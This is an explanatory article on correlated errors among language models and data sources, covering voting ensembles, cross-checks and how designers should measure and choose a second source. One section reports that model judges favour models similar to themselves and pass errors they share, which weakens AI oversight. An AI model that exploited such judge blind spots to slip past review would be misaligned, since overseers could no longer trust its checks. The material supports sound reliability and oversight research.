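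Suppose three programs each fail one of 30 tests, so none is reliable on its own. If each test were equally likely to cause a failure and the programs failed independently, their vote would pass all 30 tests with a probability of about 91%. The vote passes every test if the three failures fall on different tests, but it fails and gains nothing if two programs fail the same one. Nogueira and colleagues add up the actual gains over many groups and divide by the sum of the possible gains, because the ratio for a single group can be erratic.

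Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. The effectiveness was 0.44, which implies that voting would have reached about 0.95 if the versions had failed independently.

| Versions in the group | Effectiveness with three versions | Effectiveness with five versions |
|---|---|---|
| From one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
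| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From one prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different prompting strategies | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Groups from a single model nevertheless had higher absolute reliability, 0.94 against 0.91 with five versions. This is because more programs by strong models pass the filter, so strong models supply more of the single-model groups. Effectiveness is the fairer comparison because it accounts for the quality of the versions.

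An effectiveness below 1 doesn't prove that the models influenced each other, because the calculation for independence treats all tests of a problem as equally hard. The reliability figures are also puzzlingly high, since only about 68% of the programs that survived the filter passed every test. Averaging by problem may explain part of the gap between 68% and 0.88. The differences between the rows of the table are therefore more informative than the values.

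GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 0.98, while the best combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. At the low end, voting among five programs written by Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder did worse than the average single program.

### Edge cases and prompts

Nogueira and colleagues also scored each pair of programs by its excess of shared failures, in standard deviations. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. They conclude that failures become more aligned under harder conditions.

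Most of that increase comes from the number of tests. The score equals the correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so its maximum is 3 with ten tests and about 4.5 with 21. The two average scores correspond to correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, so edge cases make programs fail together only modestly more often. The share of pairs with a statistically significant excess rose from 66% to 72%, though more tests also make significance easier to reach.

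The prompts had almost no effect. One asked directly for a program, another for step-by-step reasoning, and the third for an unconventional solution. The scores of programs from different prompts differed by only 0.03 from those of programs from the same prompt, compared with a difference of 0.36 for different models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a similar result in competition mathematics. Some voters were told to start with small cases and others to work backwards so that their errors would be less alike, but this did not produce the expected improvement. A designer who runs one model with three differently worded prompts should therefore not count the results as three versions.

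Programs that look different can have the same fault. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on a grid's overall size and ignoring how its values were arranged. In another, 254 programs ran out of time on large inputs because they counted step by step instead of using a formula, and four models wrote 209 of them. The experiment counts timeouts like any other failure even though the caller can see them, so it overstates how many joint failures a cross-check would miss.

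*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) tested ten models from five families. Choosing the program that most resembled the others often led to a popular but wrong solution, which the paper calls the "popularity trap". Selecting for diversity worked better, and at best achieved 95% of what a perfect choice from the pool would have achieved.

### When two models are both wrong

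An agent compares answers more often than programs, and this comparison can't catch an error when the answers are identical and wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. It uses existing results from two public leaderboards, for models released up to late 2024.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
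|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance level is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than expected by chance. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option in 99.9% of cases, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

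In a regression, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, and sharing an architecture raised it by 8 on HuggingFace. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their estimated agreement rose by about 13 points on Helm and 5 on HuggingFace. On Helm, two such models from different companies would therefore tend to share more wrong answers than two models of average accuracy from the same company.

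Part of this may not reflect shared mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, and the leaderboard will count their answers as identical errors. The researchers acknowledge that some wrong options are also closer to the truth than others and attract models that know more. Neither effect helps a designer much, because a cross-check will miss a wrong answer that the models share, whatever drew them to it.

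The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found even more agreement. In it, 15 models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without web access. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, along with older and smaller ones such as Llama 3.3 70B and Command R. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure would be somewhat inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, since one model always agrees with itself.

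The hardest questions also show that models can make the same error without sharing a misconception. Some questions asked about a document the models did not receive, one concerned a court ruling issued after their training, and one contained a mistake. For others, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models tended to choose a concrete option instead. Two tools that lack the same information would fail together, and giving either of them the missing document would help more than adding a third tool.

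### Models as judges

Designers often have one model check another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows how errors shared by the two models distort the result when the checking model's own answers serve as the answer key.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the model it judges answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. The judge approves the 55 shared right answers and any shared wrong answers, and rejects the 5 answers that only the model got right. If the two give the same wrong answer on a third of the 15 questions, as expected by chance, the judge approves 5 wrong answers and gives the model its correct score of 60. At the 60% rate measured on Helm, the judge approves 9 wrong answers and gives the model 64.

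In the leaderboard data, judges generally overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. A judge with this bias, used to check an agent's tools, would pass wrong answers that it would have given too and fail right answers beyond its ability.

A judge may of course assess an answer without first choosing one of its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested that case with nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. The judges read free-text answers by 39 models to difficult questions and decided from their own knowledge whether each was right. The researchers measured the similarity between judge and model separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Their measure is

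(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where the expected agreement follows from the two models' accuracies. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement, and the measure can take into account how much probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because good models resemble good judges, but after controlling for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. The study doesn't show that similarity causes the higher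 scores, because nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge, with its ability unchanged, to see whether its score drops.

Newer judges are no more independent than these older ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers on 400 examples with known labels. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight judges, and two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. So when one of these judges is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. With only two options, judges that are both wrong pick the same answer, so comparing their choices would catch fewer than half of one judge's errors.

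Adjusting for difficulty, measured by how the small judges did, left the average correlation among six frontier judges (these three and three Gemini models) practically unchanged. This doesn't fully rule out difficulty as an explanation for the result, because an example can be hard for frontier models but no harder than usual for small ones.

On 300 examples about safety, the three frontier judges averaged 71%, but their majority vote reached only 68%. This happens when most versions are wrong on the hard inputs and outvote the one that is right.

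### A vote against the best model

On the Colombian questions, a vote among all 15 models scored 0.843 and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, a difference of about 19 questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one was right.

The same vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was well above their average of 0.746. Whether voting helped depends on what the designer would have used otherwise. The models had equal votes despite very unequal accuracies, the lowest being 0.577. A vote among the best four might have done better. The result is still evidence against adding models just because they are available.

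Two other studies compare a large panel with its best member.

| Task | Models in the vote | Vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same question, other sentences (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation fits a story? (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Questions about images (VQAv2) | 17 | 86.7% | 86.3% |

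The three middle rows come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A hundred people had labelled each example, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

Kohli expresses the correlation as a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

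k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. For the MNLI sentences ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The formula describes how much information the votes contain and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* warns.

Unanimous agreement was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it might seem. All nine judges chose the same label for 319 of the 1,000 MNLI examples, and 29 of those labels were wrong. A rule that accepts an answer only if all nine models agree would have left about two thirds of the examples undecided and been wrong on 9% of the answers it accepted. Some of the sentences are ambiguous even to people, so the human labellers' majority label may not always be correct. Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 7% to 14% of the vote's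 shortfall on this task, but measures difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, which may differ from how difficult an example is for a model.

The last row is from *Hidden Clones* (2026), where each of the 17 models had one vote and five belonged to the same family, Qwen2.5-VL. The vote did slightly better than the best model overall, but on 2.5% of the questions, related models made the same mistake and helped to outvote the best model's correct answer.

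All these tasks have few possible answers or, as with the images, short ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that voting can succeed despite substantial correlation when there are many possible wrong answers. If 40% of the answers to a calculation are right and the other 60% are scattered over dozens of numbers, the right answer has the most votes. It would lose this advantage if many of the wrong answers were the same value, such as the unfiltered total from the soil catalogue.

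### Do better models share more errors?

The studies appear to disagree about whether better models make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that more accurate models share more errors, but Nogueira and colleagues find that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways. This matters to a designer who could use two good models and is deciding whether to replace one with a weaker model.

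| Study | Models | Task | Measure | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | 349 and 71, up to late 2024 | Multiple choice | How often two wrong answers match | Match more often |
| Goel and colleagues | 130 open-weight models | Multiple choice | Agreement beyond chance | Are more alike |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 12 small and medium-sized | Contest programs | Shared failures beyond chance | Are less alike |
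| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 6 frontier and 5 small | Choosing between two answers | Correlation between errors | Are more alike |

The first and third rows measure different things. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 400 of 1,000 questions. They are both wrong on 200 of them and give the same wrong answer on 100. Two strong models are each wrong on 50, both wrong on 10 and give the same wrong answer on 9. The strong pair is far more alike by the first measure, because when both models are wrong, their answers match 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the weak pair. But comparing answers misses only 18% of each strong model's errors, compared with 25% of each weak model's. A pair can therefore "share more errors" by the first measure without making a cross-check less useful.

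The score that Nogueira and colleagues use has its own bias, which makes pairs of unequal quality look more independent than they are. Suppose a strong program fails one of ten tests and a weak program fails five, including that one. The pair scores only 1, even though every failure of the strong program is shared, while two weak programs that fail the same five tests score 3. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, was unequal, with 80% and 45% of their programs fully correct.

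The measures can't explain everything. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also measures whether two models fail on the same item, and the bias hardly applies to its three strongest judges because they were about equally accurate. Yet they were much more alike than the weak judges. The task there was different, since a judge choosing between two answers can be wrong in only one way, whereas a program can fail through slow code, an overflow or a misread rule. In the contest problems, weak models made many of the same elementary mistakes, which strong models avoided. The strong models' remaining failures may therefore look more varied, at least until the models reach a difficulty they all misjudge.

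Ron and colleagues' agents mostly ran stronger models than the twelve in the contest study, and more than half of the programs they wrote were flawless. But 18 of the 21 programs that failed at all had the same fault. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. This is evidence against difficulty being the main cause of similarity in multiple-choice tests, though the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

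For judgements and multiple-choice answers, the evidence suggests that better models share more of their errors, and the newest frontier models fit that pattern. Whether the pattern holds for programs is still an open question, because nobody has run the newest models on hundreds of programming problems. Even in the contest study, pairs of strong models were the most reliable but achieved only a moderate share of the possible gain.

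## Choosing and measuring a second source

Two models may share most of their errors on one task and few on another, so a designer can't tell from published figures how useful a cross-check will be. The designer has to list what each candidate source shares with the agent's tool, prefer the one that shares least where the tool tends to go wrong, and test the pair on labelled calls (calls with a known right answer). The designer should then compare the result with what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

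### What two sources can share

| What they share | A wrong answer both would give | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream data | Two price services pass on the same outdated price | Ask each provider who supplies its data |
| Specification or prompt | Two models count samples from 2020 as "after 2020" | Let someone who didn't write the instructions look for a second reading |
| Library | Two tools use a date library that puts a sale at 00:30 on the wrong day | Compare the packages the tools use |
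| Base model | Two products run the same language model under different names | Ask the vendors |
| Training data | Two models repeat an old tax rate from the web | Test both on facts that changed recently |
| The agent's own query | Two weather services receive the name of the wrong city | Compare the query with the user's words |

Suppose an agent values 100 shares by querying two price services. They have different interfaces, but both buy their closing prices from the same data company. The company misses an update and repeats the previous day's price of €48 instead of €52. One service returns "48.00 EUR" and the other returns 4800 cents. The answers match after conversion, so the comparison passes, and the agent's valuation is €400 too low.

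The same happens every time the feed is wrong. If the feed is wrong on 100 of 10,000 requests and each service adds 10 errors of its own, the comparison reveals only about 10 of the first service's 110 wrong prices.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, found many such arrangements when they compared 55 stock websites and 38 flight websites in 2011. Eleven of the stock sites took their data from a single company. Among the flight sites were five groups with shared data. Within each of the two largest groups, with five and four sites, the sites gave identical values wherever their data overlapped, but those values were right only 71% and 53% of the time, respectively. Choosing the most common value across all the flight sites gave the right answer for 86.4% of the data. Keeping only one site from each group raised this to 92.7%.

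They recognised the groups from partner logos, redirected queries and search forms that one site had embedded from another. An API shows none of these signs. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes checking an agent's important claims against independent sources, for instance by comparing a share price of $150 with the $148.50 that another finance API reports. This adds 200 to 500 milliseconds, which is worthwhile if the second API has its own data but not if it buys the same feed as the first.

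The agent's query is the easiest shared cause to overlook because it lies outside both tools. If a user asks about the weather in Córdoba, Argentina, and the agent requests Córdoba, Spain, two accurate weather services will agree on the temperature in the wrong city. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes tests that put wrong values, such as a different city, into tool calls. In one run, the agent copied the wrong city's value into its answer. Giving a second model the user's original words removes only part of this risk. If the user wrote only "Córdoba", both models may still choose the wrong city, so the agent has to ask the user which one they mean.

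### Ranking the candidates

The table starts with the source that shares the most.

| Second source | What it still shares with the first | Basis for placing it above the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | Everything except random variation in its output | – |
| Another model | Instructions, documents and probably much of the training data | Experiments |
| Another algorithm on the same data | The data and the reading of the request | Mostly reasoning |
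| Data that someone else collected | The reading of the request, and sometimes definitions | Some evidence, otherwise reasoning |
| A direct measurement | The choice of what to measure | Mostly reasoning |

The evidence is strongest for using a different model as the second source instead of the same model again. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, every one of the twelve models gained more from voting with other models than from voting with more of its own programs. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing among 12 answers that one model, Qwen3-235B, had given to the same problem. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, choosing the model's most frequent answer solved 11, while choosing the answer favoured by a panel of four different models solved 17. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 percentage points, which could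 be due to chance.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested models as reviewers instead of voters. They reviewed 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, probably all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than adding a second review by the original model. The study is small, has a single author, and has incomplete records of the same-model reviews.

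Replacing the algorithm removes faults in the method, such as the circle tool's wrong formula, but only if the new algorithm uses a different method. Changing the programming language did not remove the circle mistake from the coding agents' programs, but switching to a test of whether three discs overlap would. No experiment cited here directly compares replacing the algorithm with changing the model.

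The flight data show that separately collected data can be more useful than another copy, but they don't show how it compares with a new algorithm. Separately collected data also causes false alarms. In the cases that Li and colleagues examined by hand, about a third of the differences between flight sites and nearly half of those between stock sites came from ambiguous definitions. For example, some flight sites defined departure time as when the plane left the gate, and others as when it took off.

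A direct measurement, such as weighing a parcel, is better than looking up the weight in two databases. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that agents became more reliable when software checked the actual state before repeating an uncertain call, such as one that had timed out. The failures it studies include out-of-date readings, so even a measurement can be wrong if it is taken too soon.

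The right order depends on where the tool's errors come from. For the soil catalogue, another model that reads the same documentation will use the same misnamed filter, while downloading the records avoids it. A different catalogue doesn't help, because the question is how many samples this one holds.

### Measuring a pair on 400 calls

Suppose a designer has 400 calls with known right answers. Tool A, which the agent already uses, is wrong on 40 of them. Tool B, the candidate second source, is wrong on 32, and both are wrong on 16. On 12 of those 16, they give the same wrong answer.

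| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 344 | 16 | 360 |
| A wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 368 | 32 | 400 |

If the two failed independently, both would be wrong on 40 × 32 / 400, or 3.2, calls on average. Both were actually wrong on 16, five times as many. On Nogueira and colleagues' score, the excess is almost eight standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

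If the agent accepts only answers on which A and B agree, it accepts the 344 that both get right and the 12 identical wrong ones. Its error rate is then 12 in 356, or 3.4%, compared with 10% for A alone. If A and B failed independently, and three-quarters of their joint failures were still identical, there would be 2.4 wrong answers in about 334, or 0.7%. The cross-check is therefore useful, but the error rate it leaves is almost five times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

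The other 44 calls raise an alarm. A is wrong in 28 of them, so the check catches 28 of A's 40 errors, a coverage of 70%. A is right and B is wrong in the remaining 16, a false alarm rate of 16 in 360, or 4.4%. Coverage and false alarm rate also describe an acceptance test, so a designer can compare the two kinds of check directly.

The labels have to include calls on which the tools agree. A tester who investigates only the 44 disagreements will find four joint failures but miss all 12 identical wrong answers, which are among the 356 calls where the tools agreed. The labels should also come from a person or a trusted record, because a model used as a judge may share the tools' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating every pair of model and judge against known answers.

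Liu gives a formula for the probability that several sources all return the same wrong answer. For two sources with average accuracy a and an error correlation of ρ, it reduces to

s² (1 − a) [(1 − a)(1 − ρ) + ρ],

where s is the probability that a source, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. In the example, a is 0.91, ρ is 0.39 and s² is 0.75, which gives 0.03, or 12 calls in 400. The formula suggests two ways to reduce that number. A source whose errors were uncorrelated with A's would bring it down to about 2.4. Asking a question with more possible answers, such as a count instead of a yes or no, might reduce s² to 0.25 and the number to 4, without a new source.

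Liu found that all four models in a panel gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of the science questions and 14.3% of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. The rate was 4.0% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, higher than on the science questions, although the paper describes the rate for mathematics as near zero. It was zero on two competitions, but each had only 30 problems, so the true rate could be almost 10%.

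### How many calls to label

If the true rate of identical wrong answers is r, the probability of seeing none in n random calls is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A designer who finds no identical wrong answer in 300 calls can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls with no identical wrong answer.

The number of A's errors matters more than the number of calls. If A is wrong on 30 of those 300 calls and B never gives the same wrong answer, the check may still miss almost 10% of A's errors. In the 400-call example, the check missed 12 of 40 errors, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 45%. The 3.4% error rate among accepted answers has an interval of about 2% to 6%.

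A random sample contains few of the hard inputs, those on which both sources are likely to fail. The designer should add more of them, such as flat triangles, dates at the cut-off, names with two spellings and requests that have caused trouble before. The results then need weighting to match real use. If 10% of real calls are hard and the designer labels 200 hard and 200 ordinary ones, the failure rate on the hard calls gets a weight of 0.1 and the rate on the ordinary calls gets 0.9.

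| Kind of call | Share of real calls | Labelled | Identical wrong answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

The raw rate of 17 in 400, or 4.3%, greatly overstates the rate in real use, because hard cases make up half the sample but only 10% of the traffic. Weighting by traffic gives 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or 1.25%. A random sample of 400 would have contained about five identical wrong answers, too few to reveal a pattern, whereas the 16 found among the hard cases can show which misreading the sources share. The ordinary calls still need a fair number of labels, because they make up 90% of the traffic and one identical error in 200 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

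The measurement is no longer valid once a model, an API or a prompt changes. A provider may replace a model without changing its name. Song, for instance, could record which models he had requested but not which ones had answered. The designer should keep the labelled calls, add new ones from time to time in case models have trained on the old ones, and rerun the whole set after every known change.

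Between these tests, the software can track how often the tools disagree, which requires no labels. In the example, A and B disagree on 11% of calls, so 1,000 calls should produce about 110 disagreements, usually between 90 and 130. A fall to 60 could mean that both tools have improved or that B has begun to buy A's data, and new labels are needed to tell which.

### Choosing by complementary errors

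The most accurate candidate may not be the best second source. The table compares B with two other candidates on the same 400 calls, 40 of which A gets wrong.

| Second source | Its own errors | Errors shared with A | Identical wrong answers | Calls flagged | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 32 | 16 | 12 | 44 | 3.4% |
| C | 24 | 20 | 18 | 26 | 4.8% |
| D | 60 | 8 | 6 | 86 | 1.9% |

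C is the most accurate candidate but the least useful for catching A's errors, because it usually fails on the same calls as A. D is the least accurate and catches 34 of the 40 errors, but it raises almost twice as many alarms as B. The best choice depends on how much trouble an alarm causes. A candidate's usefulness for detection depends on how often it avoids repeating A's wrong answer. If the software will also use the candidate's answer after rejecting A's, the candidate has to be right on those calls.

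Kotte (2026), in *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, tested this way of choosing on models that label words in a sentence, for example as a place or a date. The second model left the first model's labels unchanged and helped decide which sentences a person should review. Across 576 pairings, picking the second model that was most often right on the first model's errors achieved 82% of the benefit of the best second model. Picking the one with the best overall accuracy score achieved 69%, about the same as picking at random. Using a second copy of the first model, trained from a different random start, achieved 46%.

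Kotte then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on a new dataset, where it achieved 89% of the best possible benefit, compared with 76% for a random choice. About 100 labelled errors from the first model were enough to apply the rule. If a tool is wrong on 10% of its calls, finding 100 errors in random traffic takes about 1,000 labels. At 2%, it takes about 5,000, which is another reason to look for hard inputs.

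The benefit also depended on which model was added to which. On one dataset, adding Gemma to another model, XLM-R, helped four times as much as adding XLM-R to Gemma, so a designer who swaps the roles in a pair needs to measure the benefit again. Reducing the second model's probabilities to a single label halved the benefit, so software with access to a model's confidence should record more than "agree" or "disagree".

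These results should be applied cautiously when an agent's tool is a language model. When the first model was a decoder, the type of network behind most language models, the rule worked about as well as choosing by overall accuracy score. Its advantage came from first models of a different type. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) gives some support for using the rule with language models. In its tests, several models proposed answers and another model summarised them. The most accurate proposer did not always help the summariser most, and selecting for diversity alone also failed.

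### A method for choosing several models

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, deal with the choice of k models from a larger pool, for questions with two possible answers. They assume that each model's performance on a question has a part common to all models and a part of its own:

Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ.

U is the common factor, which can represent how easy the question is, and ξⱼ is model j's own random variation. Both follow a standard normal distribution. Model j answers wrongly when Zⱼ falls below a threshold that depends on its error rate. ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden values Z. The larger it is, the more weight U has and the more often the models fail together. ρ is higher than the correlation between the models' errors. For A and B in the 400-call example, ρ is about 0.7 and the error correlation is 0.39.

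If the models are independent, so that ρ is zero, choosing the k most accurate is optimal. Turkmen and colleagues prove this, and also that with a positive ρ the error rate can't fall to zero however many models the designer adds. If all models have an accuracy of α, which must be above one half, and the same ρ, the limit is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that a very large group reveals U almost exactly, but on questions where U is very low, most models are wrong. At 90% accuracy, the limit is 7.6% for a ρ of 0.8 and 2.1% for a ρ of 0.4. Choosing models that are less alike can therefore achieve something that adding more similar ones can't.

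Their selection method starts with the model whose answers give the most information about the right answer. It then repeatedly adds the model that gives the most further information, once the answers of those already chosen are known. In the notation of information theory, the gain from adding model j to the chosen set S is

I(Y; Xⱼ | X_S),

where Y is the right answer, Xⱼ the new model's answer and X_S the answers of the chosen models. If errors are equally likely whether the right answer is "true" or "false", the gain splits into three terms: what model j reveals about Y alone, minus the overlap between its answers and the group's, plus the information its errors share with theirs. The plus sign is surprising, but known shared errors help the combining rule interpret the answers. If two models often fail together, for example, the rule can give their agreement less weight.

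The method was tested with 12 models on 8,366 true-or-false questions adapted from medical exams. The average ρ was 0.55. Between models of the same family, ρ was about 0.7 to 0.8, and across families it was 0.4 to 0.5. In one run, the method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simpler rule that only avoided overlapping answers brought in much weaker models. With five models, the average error was 16.3% for the method and 17.0% for choosing the five most accurate models. On general-knowledge questions with four models, the errors were 14.4% and 15.0%, respectively.

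The gains are small. In one run GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the medical questions, so five carefully chosen models would have removed fewer than one in 20 of its errors. Using the whole pool of 12 made the results worse, because the combining rule has to learn what each pattern of answers means and had only about 6,700 labelled questions to learn from. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, compared with 32 for five. On film reviews, where the average ρ was 0.90, no selection of models could improve the results much. For an agent, the useful part of the method is keeping the tool already in use and judging each candidate by what it adds.

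### Signs of a worthless cross-check

Several signs are visible before anyone has labelled hundreds of calls.

- The sources agree almost completely on inputs known to be hard. If A is wrong on 20% of these inputs and the sources disagree on only 1%, they give the same wrong answer on at least 19%.
- They share odd details, such as the same misspelt name, the same missing record or the same time of last update.
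- They fail or go out of date at the same moment, which suggests a common supplier.
- They agree on an unusual wrong number. Two sources can easily be wrong in the same way about a yes-or-no question, but an identical wrong total of 1,187 almost certainly has a common cause.
- The second source saw the first one's answer, or received a query that the first model wrote.
- Every disagreement turns out to be a difference in format or definition, or a mistake by the second source. The check then produces only false alarms.

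Two sources with no supplier in common can still share a cause of failure, as the nearly identical errors of the Google and Writer models showed. Planting an error is a poor way to check for this, because it tests whether the comparison code works, not whether the sources fail independently.

### What else the money could buy

A second source usually costs about as much per call as the first. To compare it with the alternatives, the designer has to count alarms as well as wrong answers. The table continues the 400-call example and assumes that handling an alarm costs a tenth as much as using a wrong answer. Apart from A and B, the figures are assumptions, and the table excludes running costs.

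| Measure | Wrong answers used | Alarms | Total harm, in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| A with clearer documentation | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| A with an acceptance test (60% coverage, 3% false alarms) | 16 | 35 | 19.5 |
| A checked by B | 12 | 44 | 16.4 |
| A better tool, wrong on 4% of calls | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| A checked by B, both with clearer documentation | 2 | 44 | 6.4 |

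Here the better tool gives more wrong answers than the cross-check but raises no alarms, so the two are about equally good. The acceptance test is nearly as good. Using B instead of the test is worthwhile only if 400 calls to B cost less than running the test plus about three wrong answers.

Clearer documentation seems to help little by itself, but it works well with the cross-check. In the table, 10 of the 12 identical wrong answers are assumed to come from one ambiguous phrase. Correcting that phrase removes errors that comparison can't find, so the wrong answers fall from 12 to 2 without any more alarms. The correction also has to be made only once. A designer should therefore examine the identical wrong answers in the labelled set before adding a third source.

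The evidence on models favours testing a better single model before adding a second. Nogueira and colleagues recommend this because none of their combinations beat the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly recommends using better models or giving models the relevant documents. Kotte's results vary by dataset. On one, adding a second copy of XLM-R avoided 5.5 wrong outputs per 1,000 requests and kept 82% of the speed, while adding Gemma avoided 7.4 but kept only about a quarter of the speed. A second copy is usually the worst choice, but here it offered the better trade-off. On another dataset, where Gemma was the more accurate model, using Gemma alone avoided 12.2 wrong outputs per 1,000 requests.

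A good acceptance test can also be hard to beat when the rules are explicit. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes one for shell commands, the text instructions that an agent sends to an operating system. Without running any of the 9,930 commands, the test caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and raised false alarms on 10.0% of the valid ones. Two of its parts, which check the syntax and whether the named program exists, caught half of all the errors and raised no false alarms. But the test only covers invalid commands, so a valid command that deletes the wrong folder passes. For such a command, money is better spent on comparing the folder's name with the user's request.
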